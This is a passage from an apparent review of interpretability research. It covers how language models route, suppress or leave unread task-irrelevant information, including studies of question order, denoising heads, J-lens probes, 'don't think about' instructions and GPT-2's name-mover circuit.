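| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.14 | 0.21 → 16.7 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 |

The heads switched almost entirely from one fact to the other, and this was not specific to the chosen heads. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch, the median score in the later layers was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. Since the prompt and the weights stayed the same, the edit must have caused the switch. The two questions differ by only one digit, though, so the edit may have done little more than change which number the model represented, which is a simpler kind of task state than one for finding antonyms.

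The response of Gemma's H3 to Fact 1 fell by more than 99%, but the edit began after the facts, so it could not have changed how Fact 1 was represented at its own tokens. H3 may have stopped reading from Fact 1's position, which would be non-routing, or an earlier head may have stopped passing the fact on. Distinguishing these explanations would require attention weights or probes at the positions in between.

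Neither head caused the switch by itself. Restoring H2 or H3 to its original output, with the edit still in place, reversed only 0.6 to 1.6% of the change in the margin. The switch may depend on many heads, or other heads may compensate when one changes.

### Predicting one head from another

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the edit changes how H3 responds to H2. For each prompt, they pushed H2 along two directions, recorded the changes in H3, and built a linear map from the changes in H2 to the changes in H3. They made one map with the edit and one without it. They then replaced H2's output with the output it has when one fact is different, and used the maps to predict the change in H3.

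Suppose, in a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, that a push of 2 at H2 moves H3 by 1 without the edit and by 0.2 with it. The slopes are 0.5 and 0.1, and their average is 0.3. If a changed fact moves H2 by 3 in the run without the edit, the map for that run predicts a change of 1.5 in H3, and the averaged map predicts 0.9. If H3 actually moves by 1.4, the squared error is 0.01 for the run's own map and 0.25 for the averaged map.

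Using the map for the current state instead of the averaged map reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

| Model | Predicting no change in H3 | Averaged map | Map for the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0408 | 0.0161 | 0.0075 |
| Qwen | 0.1240 | 0.1052 | 0.1000 |

Compared with predicting no change, the map for the current state reduces error by 82% in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. Neither map predicts Qwen's H3 well, so choosing the right one cannot help much. The 5.0% is therefore weak evidence that the task changes the connection between heads less in Qwen than in Gemma.

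Qwen's H3 may respond less linearly, or changing a fact may move H2 in directions that the two pushes did not cover. The formula for the map could also contribute, because it averages the results of the two pushes and so predicts only half the response to either one if their directions are at right angles. In both models, the maps come from the same prompt as the prediction, so the results do not show that a map would work on a new prompt.

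A last experiment kept both the instruction and the change at H2 fixed. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked whether two links were both present. The first link was absent, so the answer was "false" with or without the second, but adding the first link would change the answer to "true" only if the second was present. The change at H2 imitated the first link appearing. H3's average squared response to it was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen when the second link was present as when it was absent.

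This resembles partial non-reading, because the same signal leaves H2 but affects H3 less when the signal is irrelevant. However, the effect was not consistent in Gemma. After correction for random pushes, it reversed slightly when the two links swapped roles.

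## Is irrelevant information removed, or does it stay unread?

As in Mohapatra and Bassett's graph experiments, a question placed after a passage cannot change how the model encodes the passage, so the model can only select relevant information when later tokens read it. If the question comes first, the model could also remove or weaken irrelevant information as it encodes the passage. Comparing the two orders can help show whether models do this.

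### Putting the question before or after the passage

Putting the question before the passage lowers accuracy in most tests, although it might seem to help a model pick out relevant information. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) reports that older models such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2 averaged 49.9% when the passage came first and 36.4% when the question did. The question-first order was better in two cases, by about one point.

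The gap persists in newer models. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and the answer options. They argue that a model that reads the options first has to encode them without knowing what the passage says, and can compare them with the passage only at the end.

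To test this, they copied the options' activations from the passage-first run into the options-first run, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. They also blocked the options from attending to the passage in the passage-first order, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% for the options-first order, so the block itself probably caused some additional errors.

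*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured how a question affects the way models that read images encode an image. It compared the vectors for the image's patches when a question was present with those for the same image shown alone. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean cosine similarity was 0.91 with the question after the image and 0.86 with the question before it. A question that comes after the image cannot affect the patch vectors, so the system prompt accounts for the difference between 0.91 and 1.

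The question's own effect was modest on average, although the similarity fell to 0.62 in the most affected patches. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, the logit lens's top words for some patches changed from "boy" and "running" to words like "chase" and "ahead". This shows that the question changed the encoding, but not that it weakened anything in it.

On NaturalBench, four of the five models still did worse with the question first than with it last, while the order made no clear difference for Gemma 3 27B. The benchmark groups its questions, and a model passes a group only if it answers every question in it correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B passed 27.0% of groups with the question first and 35.1% with it last.

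Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the loss to the final position's weak attention to a question that comes before hundreds of image tokens. They tested this by cutting the final position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. With the question last, cutting attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and cutting attention to the image had no effect. With the question first, cutting attention to the question had almost no effect, and cutting attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

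When the question came after the image, the question's tokens could select what to read from the image and probably carried that information to the answer. However, these effects were measured on yes/no questions that the model did poorly on, getting fewer than 60% right in either order. Putting the question both before and after the image recovered most of the loss on the benchmarks.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related result for text. It compares two language models before and after fine-tuning, with the question placed before the text. When activations were copied between the two versions of a model at a middle layer, the text's activations alone did not account for the difference between the versions. Activations at the few positions after the text transferred 42 to 49% of the difference in three of four cases and all of it in the fourth. Later positions can therefore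 carry much of the effect of fine-tuning even when the question comes first. But this comparison is between versions of a model, not between instructions, and by the middle layers the later positions had already taken in information from the text.

### Do examples remove irrelevant information?

*Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that labelled examples help a model mainly by removing information the task does not need. Without examples, a prompt such as "Donald Trump, label:" fits many tasks, so the model may answer "President" when the intended label is "Male".

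They first tested whether a filter on the last token's vector h could make the model do the intended task without examples:

h′ = h · W_enc · W_dec

W_enc reduces the vector to r numbers, and W_dec expands them back to full size, so h′ can vary along at most r directions. Cho and colleagues trained both matrices so that the model would give the right answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. After the filter, the last token could no longer attend to earlier tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions, a filter with r = 2 raised accuracy on movie-review sentiment far above its near-zero starting level.

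But the filter does more than remove information. Cho and colleagues trained a filter to answer "positive" or "negative", then retrained only W_dec to answer "A" or "B". Accuracy was 84%, compared with 0% when they retrained only W_enc. W_dec evidently turns the remaining information into the required words, so the filter's success does not show that removal alone would have worked.

The next step was to see whether examples produce a similar change without a filter. Cho and colleagues collected the last token's vectors from many prompts and calculated two measures. Eccentricity is the share of the total variance that lies along the direction with the most variance. Covariance flux is

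‖Cov(H · W_enc · W_dec)‖ / ‖Cov(H)‖

where H contains the vectors, Cov is their covariance matrix, and ‖·‖ adds up the matrix's singular values, which gives the total variance. The filter comes from the earlier experiment, so the flux estimates how much of the variation between prompts concerns the task.

Suppose reviews vary only in sentiment and topic, and only sentiment is relevant to the task. The network represents the two along perpendicular directions, and a filter discards topic while leaving sentiment unchanged.

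| Case | Variance from sentiment | Variance from topic | Eccentricity | Covariance flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Topic weakened | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Topic weakened further | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Topic unchanged, sentiment amplified | 12 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, the flux rose in the middle and later layers as Cho and colleagues added examples, and it closely followed accuracy in the later layers. Eccentricity reached about 60%. On one sentiment dataset, eccentricity fell before it rose, as it does in the invented example when the topic gradually weakens. Positive and negative reviews in that dataset at first differed mainly along the direction with the third most variance, but with four examples they differed along the direction with the most variance.

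However, both measures are ratios, so they cannot distinguish attenuation, where the topic is weakened, from relative suppression, where sentiment is amplified. They also cannot show that the topic has been removed, because a probe might still decode a topic that contributes little variance.

Written instructions did not produce this change. On the same sentiment dataset, Llama 3.2 1B was right 4.5% of the time with no help, 22.3% with an instruction, 48.8% with an instruction that named the two labels, and 87.4% with eight examples. Yet both measures were almost the same with an instruction as with no help, which fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that models rely largely on different heads for instructions and examples. But the instructions improved accuracy much less than the examples did, so this comparison is weak evidence about models that follow instructions reliably.

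### Denoising heads

To find the components responsible, Cho and colleagues zeroed the output of one attention head at a time and recalculated the flux after that head's layer. If the flux fell by more than a chosen threshold, they called the head a denoising head. These heads outnumbered heads with the opposite effect only in the middle and later layers.

Researchers usually attribute learning from examples to a different kind of head, the induction head. When a token A appears a second time, an induction head reads from the token B that followed the first A and makes B more likely to come next. In a prompt with labelled examples, induction heads let the model copy the label of an example that resembles the new item. Cho and colleagues scored each head by how much the last token attended to the labels, and found that high-scoring heads were rarely denoising heads. A denoising head that they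 examined closely read mostly from the new item and hardly at all from the examples.

Induction heads cannot copy a label that no example contains. If all the examples are negative reviews and the new review is positive, the prompt contains no "positive" label to copy. Models still get some of these items right, and Cho and colleagues tested whether the denoising heads are the reason by removing them. The control removes the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with eight examples in the prompt. Scores are averages over six datasets, except for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose score comes from one dataset.

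| Model | Random examples: all heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads | Correct label absent: all heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.0 | 55.0 | 67.3 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 74.0 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 77.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
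| Llama 3 13B Instruct | 76.9 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 32.1 |

The denoising heads clearly matter more when the correct label is absent. Cho and colleagues write that accuracy then drops to nearly zero without them, which is true only of the smallest model. The larger models kept between about a third and three quarters of their accuracy, but the researchers searched only some of the layers in those models and may have missed other denoising heads.

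The ablations show that these heads help the model answer, but they don't show that the heads remove anything. In the invented example, a head that raised the variance due to sentiment from 1 to 12 would raise the flux from 0.25 to 0.80 without changing the variance due to topic. Deleting that head would lower the flux, so it would count as a denoising head. A head that reads the new item and writes at the last token could well be adding relevant information like this.

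Cho and colleagues also limit their claim to tasks that sort many inputs into a few categories. A filter helped the model name people's professions, but no filter helped it name the capitals of countries, where each input has its own answer. Naming a capital still requires selection, because the model must not answer with the country's language or currency. Some other mechanism probably makes that selection.

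### The same passage under two questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its paired-question experiment, which examined the passage itself instead of the last token.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage that broke off where an adjective had to follow. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the top ten words in the J-lens at any token of the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three tokens. They found similar differences for tense, dialect, register, tone and grammatical number. For example, when they asked for the next word of a passage in British spelling, the model answered "colour", although the dialect's name appeared in the J-lens at few or none of the passage's tokens.

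The model had the property itself under both questions, but whether the property's name was available to it depended on the question. Because the model needed the property to answer both questions, the property was never a distractor. The experiment shows that a model can use a property without having its name available, but it doesn't show what happens to information the model doesn't need.

A second experiment comes closer to testing suppression. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages and four kinds of task: naming the passage's language, answering a question that depended on the language, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in all four tasks. Across the passages, the language's name appeared about equally often in each task.

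They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" along the J-lens directions at the question's tokens. The model named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into it. The name of the language was present in every task but affected the answer in only some, as one would expect from non-reading. However, the edit left the passage's own tokens unchanged, so the model may have read the language from there and never carried the edited name to the positions where it wrote the continuation, which would be non-routing.

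A similar test used the number of characters in a line. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of the right width, numbers were almost absent from the J-lens. They appeared when the model was asked how long the lines were. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence that the information stays unread, because there were hardly any numbers in the J-lens to replace during that task. The model seems to track line width in another form.

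### Does an instruction change the rest of the representation?

A word in the J-lens might reflect a change in how the model encodes the whole text. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by instructing the model to imagine JavaScript as Python, the present tense as the past, a noun as a verb, or lowercase letters as capitals, using 24 texts for each instruction. They measured the property's name in the J-lens. They also built a linear probe for the property from real examples and removed the part of the probe that a few J-lens directions could reproduce.

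The instruction typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Texts that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, sentences in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

So the model did not encode JavaScript as Python in general, and an instruction can make a concept available without overwriting the text's actual properties. But the probe covers only one direction for each property, and a shift of one standard deviation is not negligible when the real effect is three. The instructions also asked the model to imagine something false, which differs somewhat from telling it to ignore something true.

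### Do the two findings conflict?

The two papers seem to disagree about whether irrelevant information survives, but they measured different things.

| | Cho and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama and Qwen, 1 to 13 billion parameters | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What sets the task | Labelled examples | A question or an instruction |
| Where they measured | Last token of the prompt | Mostly the tokens of the text |
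| What they measured | Share of variation that concerns the task | Words in the J-lens, and probes for a property |

Both could be right about the same network. Examples could make attention heads carry less of a review's topic to the last token, which would be non-routing. The measures Cho and colleagues used would then register a large change at the last token, while a probe at the review's own tokens would find no change.

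Cho and colleagues' evidence suggests that irrelevant information accounts for a smaller share of the variation at the position where the answer forms. That information could have been weakened there, never routed there, or suppressed only relative to other information, so the measures can't show that it was removed. Gurnee and colleagues' evidence suggests that models select information by making it available. A question brings a property's name into the J-space, the part of the activations that J-lens directions capture, and leaves most of the encoding unchanged. Their language experiment also suggests that a model can leave an available name unread, or at least unrouted.

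Cho and colleagues found that instructions hardly changed the last token's vectors by their measures, and Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that instructions hardly affected their probes. The image experiments are compatible with these findings, because a question could add its own concepts to the patches without erasing what the patches already encoded.

Part of the disagreement, as in the dispute over monkey cortex, is about which directions to measure. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so a measure based on total variance could easily miss a change there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space when a task requires it.

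## Can a model raise or lower a named concept on request?

Researchers have also tested whether an instruction can change how strongly a model encodes a concept unrelated to the text it is writing. They ask the model to copy a sentence such as "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories" and either to think about aquariums or not to think about them as it writes. Because the model writes the same words in every condition, any difference in its activations over the copied sentence must come from the instruction.

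The word "think" comes from the prompts. Researchers use different methods to measure how strongly the activations encode the concept.

### "Think about" and "don't think about"

Lindsey designed this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) and ran it on nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 family to Opus 4.1. Lindsey made a concept vector for each of 50 words from prompts like "Tell me about aquariums", a method that Kowalski and colleagues later adopted. Lindsey then measured the cosine between the word's vector and the activations at each token of the copied sentence, using the cosine with the vectors of unrelated words in the same run as a baseline.

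Every model encoded the word above baseline when instructed to think about it. Every model encoded it less strongly when instructed not to think about it, but most still encoded it above baseline. The strength often jumped at particular tokens, in no obvious pattern.

A positive or negative phrase near the word could cause such a gap alone, so Lindsey tried other prompts on Opus 4.1. Promising a reward or threatening a punishment if the model thought about the word produced much the same gap as the direct instructions. But the gap was much smaller or absent when "If you think about" the word was changed to "If I think about" it. Statements that the thing named by the word does or doesn't exist also had little or no effect. So the gap seems to depend on the model being asked to do something.

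The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline in the final layer, where it could make the model more likely to say the word. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had returned to baseline by the final layer.

### "Ignore" and a bare mention

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the J-lens for the same kind of test. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the J-lens over a range of layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The prompt didn't include either result, so the model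 had evidently done the calculation while copying. In the last few layers, the J-lens showed only the next piece of "crookedly".

They then ran many trials of this kind, in which they told the model to think about the target, told it to ignore the target, or gave no instruction. A trial counted as positive if the target reached the top of the J-lens at any layer and any position. The rate of positive trials was about zero with no instruction, substantial with "think about", and much lower but still above zero with "ignore".

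Telling the model "don't think about" a concept suppressed it less than telling it to "ignore" the concept. Merely mentioning the concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so "ignore" probably reduces the activation that naming the concept causes.

### Telling a model not to mention something

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, let the model write freely instead of copying. A prompt might ask Llama 3.1 8B to describe an arctic environment, then add "Do not mention white bear", "Include white bear in the description", or nothing. They trained probes to detect 17 concepts. A concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt prohibited it, and much harder when the prompt didn't mention it.

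The table gives the mean probe score at the concept's tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Layer | Concept absent | Concept prohibited | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

Layer 0 appears to be the embedding, before any attention head or MLP has acted. The identical scores there suggest that the probe just detects the words "white bear" in the prompt. The large gap between a prohibited concept and an absent one therefore mostly reflects whether the prompt names the concept. From layer 8 onwards, the prohibition lowered the score compared with the request, but by at most 0.074.

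Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to rule out this explanation with prohibitions that described the concept without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probes still detected the concept more strongly than when it was absent, in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. But those scores are averages over all tokens, and a probe for white bears could well respond to a description of one.

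Scores at the last token are more informative about suppression, because the concept has to reach that token from earlier in the prompt. Under a prohibition, the score peaked in roughly the first four layers and then declined, whereas under a request it stayed high through the later layers. At layer 3, the score was higher under the prohibition (0.667) than under the request (0.366). The word order may explain this, since "white bear" comes at the end of the prohibition but not of the request.

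The outputs are weak evidence that a prohibited concept still influences what the model writes. Their similarity in meaning to the concept averaged 0.285 under a prohibition and 0.273 without one, which Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret as leakage. But an unrelated prohibition, such as "Do not mention flowers", gave a higher average of 0.297. They also report that no output under a prohibition named the concept, though this may be only because they excluded outputs that did. Their table has 375 outputs with the prohibition and 408 without an instruction, so up to 8% of outputs could have named the prohibited concept.

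### Twenty-five open-weight models

Kowalski and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 10 concepts, 50 sentences and models of 4 to 744 billion parameters from seven families. They compared each concept's projection with and without an instruction in the prompt.

The instruction "think about" raised the concept in nearly all the models, by up to 16 standard deviations of the baseline. The exceptions were the two GPT-OSS models, whose scores of 0.74 and 0.83 are hard to distinguish from no effect because each score comes from the layer where the effect was largest. "Do not think about" had a much smaller effect. It lowered the concept below baseline in 19 models at the most favourable layer, but by more than 0.6 standard deviations in only one, Gemma 4 31B. In the other six, the concept stayed slightly above baseline.

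Kowalski and colleagues conclude that most models can bring a concept down to about the level it has without an instruction. This is less certain because they scored each model at the layer with the lowest reading. If "do not think about" had no effect in a model's early layers but left the concept 2 standard deviations above baseline in its deep layers, the score would be about zero, and the model would seem to have returned the concept to baseline. In Gemma 3 27B, the one model for which they show results at every depth, the projection did stay near baseline throughout. But when they averaged 20 models at a fixed depth of 90%, some of the concept remained under "do not think about", mostly at punctuation and determiners.

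They suggest that these tokens have room for an unrelated concept because copying the sentence requires little information from them. A noun's vector, by contrast, has to encode that noun, or the copy will fail.

Control was concentrated in the deeper half of the network. The "think about" instruction had its largest effect in the last 15% of the layers in 19 of the 25 models. Control did not grow with model size, as the four Qwen 3.5 models illustrate. The table gives the change from baseline in standard deviations, again at the layer where each instruction worked best.

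| Parameters (billions) | Rise with "think about" | Fall with "do not think about" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.27 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 12.93 | 0.56 |
| 122 | 8.14 | 0.21 |
| 397 | 11.28 | 0.43 |

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, had the best overall score for control. Within most families, newer models scored lower than older ones. Among Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues found that "think about" tended to work better in larger models, while Lindsey found that less capable models typically had a larger gap between the two instructions. These measures are too different to show whether Claude models follow the same pattern as the open-weight models.

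Models could also adjust a concept's strength. When prompted to think at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, 11 models produced projections in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation above 0.9. Rank correlation measures only order, so a model whose projection barely changed could still score well. The word "intensely" was less reliable, and in Mistral Small 3.1 it weakened the concept.

Models mostly failed at finer control. They could place a concept roughly at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, and did best at the end. But they could not switch it on or off at an exact word, and no model could confine a concept to a layer specified in the prompt, or to punctuation or adjectives.

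Kowalski and colleagues also tested whether this control persists when Gemma 3 27B factors increasingly hard polynomials. As the problems got harder, accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, while the concept generally remained above its baseline. At the hardest level, the interval for the difference from baseline included zero. Asking the model to think about an unrelated concept did not reduce its accuracy.

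No training stage directly targets this ability. In two Olmo models with public checkpoints from different stages of training, the overall score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 by the end of pretraining, and then only slightly during later training. The ability therefore seems to come mainly from learning to predict text, but the score combines six measures, so it provides little evidence about suppression in particular.

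### Imagining something that is not in the picture

In an appendix to *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test with images. They showed Gemma 3 27B a picture of one object and had it write "This is a photo of a" followed by the object's name. The prompt also told the model to imagine a second object, told it not to think about the second object, or gave no further instruction.

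The second object's concept direction was more active with "imagine" than with "do not think about" for 95 to 99% of the 150 objects in layers 37 to 61 of 62. The direction for an unrelated object that neither prompt mentioned was more active with "imagine" in 35 to 59% of cases, so the instruction did not raise every direction.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated the comparison with directions made from pictures of the objects instead of their names, and "imagine" was higher for 85 to 93% of objects between layers 37 and 53. This might suggest that the model encoded an imagined object somewhat as it encodes a visible one. But the picture and word directions become more alike in deeper layers, so the picture result may partly repeat the word result. By layer 53, the word direction nearest to a picture direction belonged to the same object in 67% of cases.

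Both instructions name the second object, so naming it cannot explain the difference. But there was no neutral mention for comparison, so the difference could come entirely from "imagine" raising the concept, even if "do not think about" had no effect.

### Why the studies find different amounts of residue

All four studies of language models found that a concept is less active when the model is told to avoid it than when told to use it. They disagree about how much activity remains, which is unsurprising given how differently they measured it.

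| Study | Instruction | Baseline | Measure | Where | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Don't think about | Unrelated words in the same run | Cosine | Average over the copied sentence, layer by layer | Above baseline in most models |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Ignore | No instruction | Top word in the J-lens | Any layer and position | Above zero, well below "think about" |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Do not mention | Concept absent | Probe | Several choices, including the concept's own tokens | Far above baseline |
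| Kowalski and colleagues | Do not think about | No instruction | Projection | Average over the copied sentence, at the layer with the lowest reading | Near baseline in most models |

Whether a concept shows a residue can depend on the baseline. Suppose bread and every unrelated word have strength 2 when there is no instruction. The instruction "do not think about bread" leaves bread at 2 but lowers the unrelated words to 1. Bread then has no residue if the baseline is its own strength without an instruction, but it has a residue of 1 if the baseline is the unrelated words in the same run.

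The choice of layer and token biases the results of two of the studies in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as present if it ranked first anywhere, while Kowalski and colleagues averaged over tokens and then took the layer where the concept was weakest. If a concept has strength 10 at one comma and 0 at the other 19 tokens, the first method could count it as fully present, but the average is only 0.5. However, the first method found almost no residue when there was no instruction, so the method alone does not explain the residue.

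The results also depend on the choice between cosine and projection. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, for example, the cosine, which Lindsey used, would have shown more residue than the projection did.

Wording is unlikely to explain the low residue that Kowalski and colleagues found, because they used "do not think about", which suppressed concepts less than "ignore" did in the Claude models.

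None of the four studies identified how the concept loses strength. The prompt contains the concept's name, but the studies measured the concept's strength elsewhere, except for the probe study's measurements at the concept's own tokens. An instruction to avoid the concept could attenuate it at those tokens, because "don't think about" comes before the word in the prompt. The instruction could also keep attention heads from carrying the concept to the copied sentence (non-routing), or make a later component cancel it there. In the probe study, attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower on average under a prohibition than under a request, but several heads in the middle layers attended to them more.

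A low reading for a concept in a model's activations does not show that the concept was absent from the prompt or that it has no effect on what the model does.

### Is this the white-bear effect?

The name comes from experiments in which people who try not to think of a white bear think of it anyway. Researchers have applied it to language models in two senses. In the weaker sense, the concept the model is told not to think about only has to be more active than if nobody had mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues found this in Claude models, and Lindsey's results point the same way, although Lindsey used other words as the baseline. In the open-weight models, the effect was small or absent by the projection measure.

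Under the stronger definition, trying to suppress a concept makes it more active than mentioning it does. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for this effect and did not find it consistently. Their comparison was demanding, because the prompts that mentioned the concept asked the model to write about it. Gurnee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing prompts that only mentioned the concept, and these too seem to have activated it more than telling the model to "ignore" it did.

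The weaker effect needs no special explanation in a transformer, because the concept's name remains in the prompt, where attention heads can read it at every step. Information about the concept may therefore reach later tokens whatever the instruction says. Ramnauth and Scassellati propose an explanation closer to the psychological theory, in which the model must keep the concept active to check that it is not about to mention it. They acknowledge that their probes cannot test this. A better test would be to delete the concept's direction from the model's activations as it writes. If the model then mentioned the concept more often, that would mean the remaining activation had been helping it follow the instruction.

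The J-lens gives a hint of such checking. Gurnee and colleagues saw the word "damn" appear in it when a fully trained Claude model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. That suggests the model can register a failure, but it does not show that the checking keeps the concept active.

### Control without naming the concept

Defining the target by examples also avoids the problem of naming. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a live score computed from their brain activity and try to change it. They chose a direction in the activations of a Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 model and ran sentences about moral and immoral behaviour through the model. They labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to where its average activation lay along the direction. In the prompt, they then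 showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences and asked it to imitate one of the labels.

In explicit control, the model writes its own sentence. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B shifted as requested along a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and shifted further with more examples. Control was weaker along directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation between sentences. Prompts that targeted one direction also shifted activations along others, and for some directions, prompts aimed elsewhere usually had a larger effect than prompts aimed at the direction itself.

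A model can succeed at explicit control just by writing an immoral sentence, which is weak evidence that it can control its activations. Ji-An and colleagues therefore included implicit control, in which the model has to shift its activations while processing a sentence supplied by the prompt. As in the copying test, the model cannot choose its words. They conclude that models can learn to control their activations, but only along some directions. Lower activation along such a direction need not mean suppression, because the direction runs between moral and immoral behaviour, so moving away from one means moving towards the other.

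Lindsey raises a further objection to implicit control. The prompt is in effect a request for text like the labelled examples, so the model may prepare to write such text even when the prompt supplies a different sentence, and the shift in activations could be a by-product of that preparation. The copying test has a similar weakness, although the model is instructed to write only the sentence it is given.

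If the model were preparing to say the word, the concept should stay active up to the final layer. It does in the Claude 3 models but not in Opus 4.1, so this explanation is less likely for Opus 4.1. In most of the open-weight models, the effect of "think about" is largest near the end of the network, so the concept's activity in those models may partly reflect preparation to say the word.

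## Which attention heads suppress information, and how?

The experiments with named concepts did not show which components reduce a concept's influence. Researchers have found such components for simpler tasks, mostly in small models, by tracing what individual attention heads read and write. Some heads stop another head from reading a distractor (non-routing). Others lower a token's logit after earlier layers have raised it (cancellation).

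These studies number heads by layer and then by head, starting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### How GPT-2 small avoids a repeated name

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and "John" is the distractor. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the distractor's.

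They traced the computation through four steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply similar information by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) put about half of their attention on the second "John" and copy this information to "to".
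3. The information changes the queries of three name-mover heads, which also act at "to". A query is the vector that a head compares with earlier tokens to set where it reads. The changed queries make the name movers attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary".
4. The name movers copy the name they attend to, which raises the logit of "Mary".

The third step suppresses the distractor. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" and the first "John" an attention score of 2 each. Ignoring all other tokens, the softmax gives each name half of the attention. If the S-inhibition heads lower the score of "John" to 0, the share of "Mary" rises to e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88, and the head copies mostly "Mary".

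To test this step, Wang and colleagues replaced what the S-inhibition heads add to these queries with what they add when the sentence has three different names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing these heads' outputs with those from altered sentences, in which a signal pointed to the other name or to a random one. The table gives the average margin in favour of the right name.

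| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The margin is roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or reversed name signal. The position signal therefore affects the margin more than twice as much as the name signal.

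With both signals reversed, the model favours "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". The name movers could copy "John" only because it was still available at its own position. The S-inhibition heads write at "to", which comes after both names, so they cannot change the vectors at the names' positions. This is good evidence that the heads suppress a name by non-routing rather than by removing or attenuating it.

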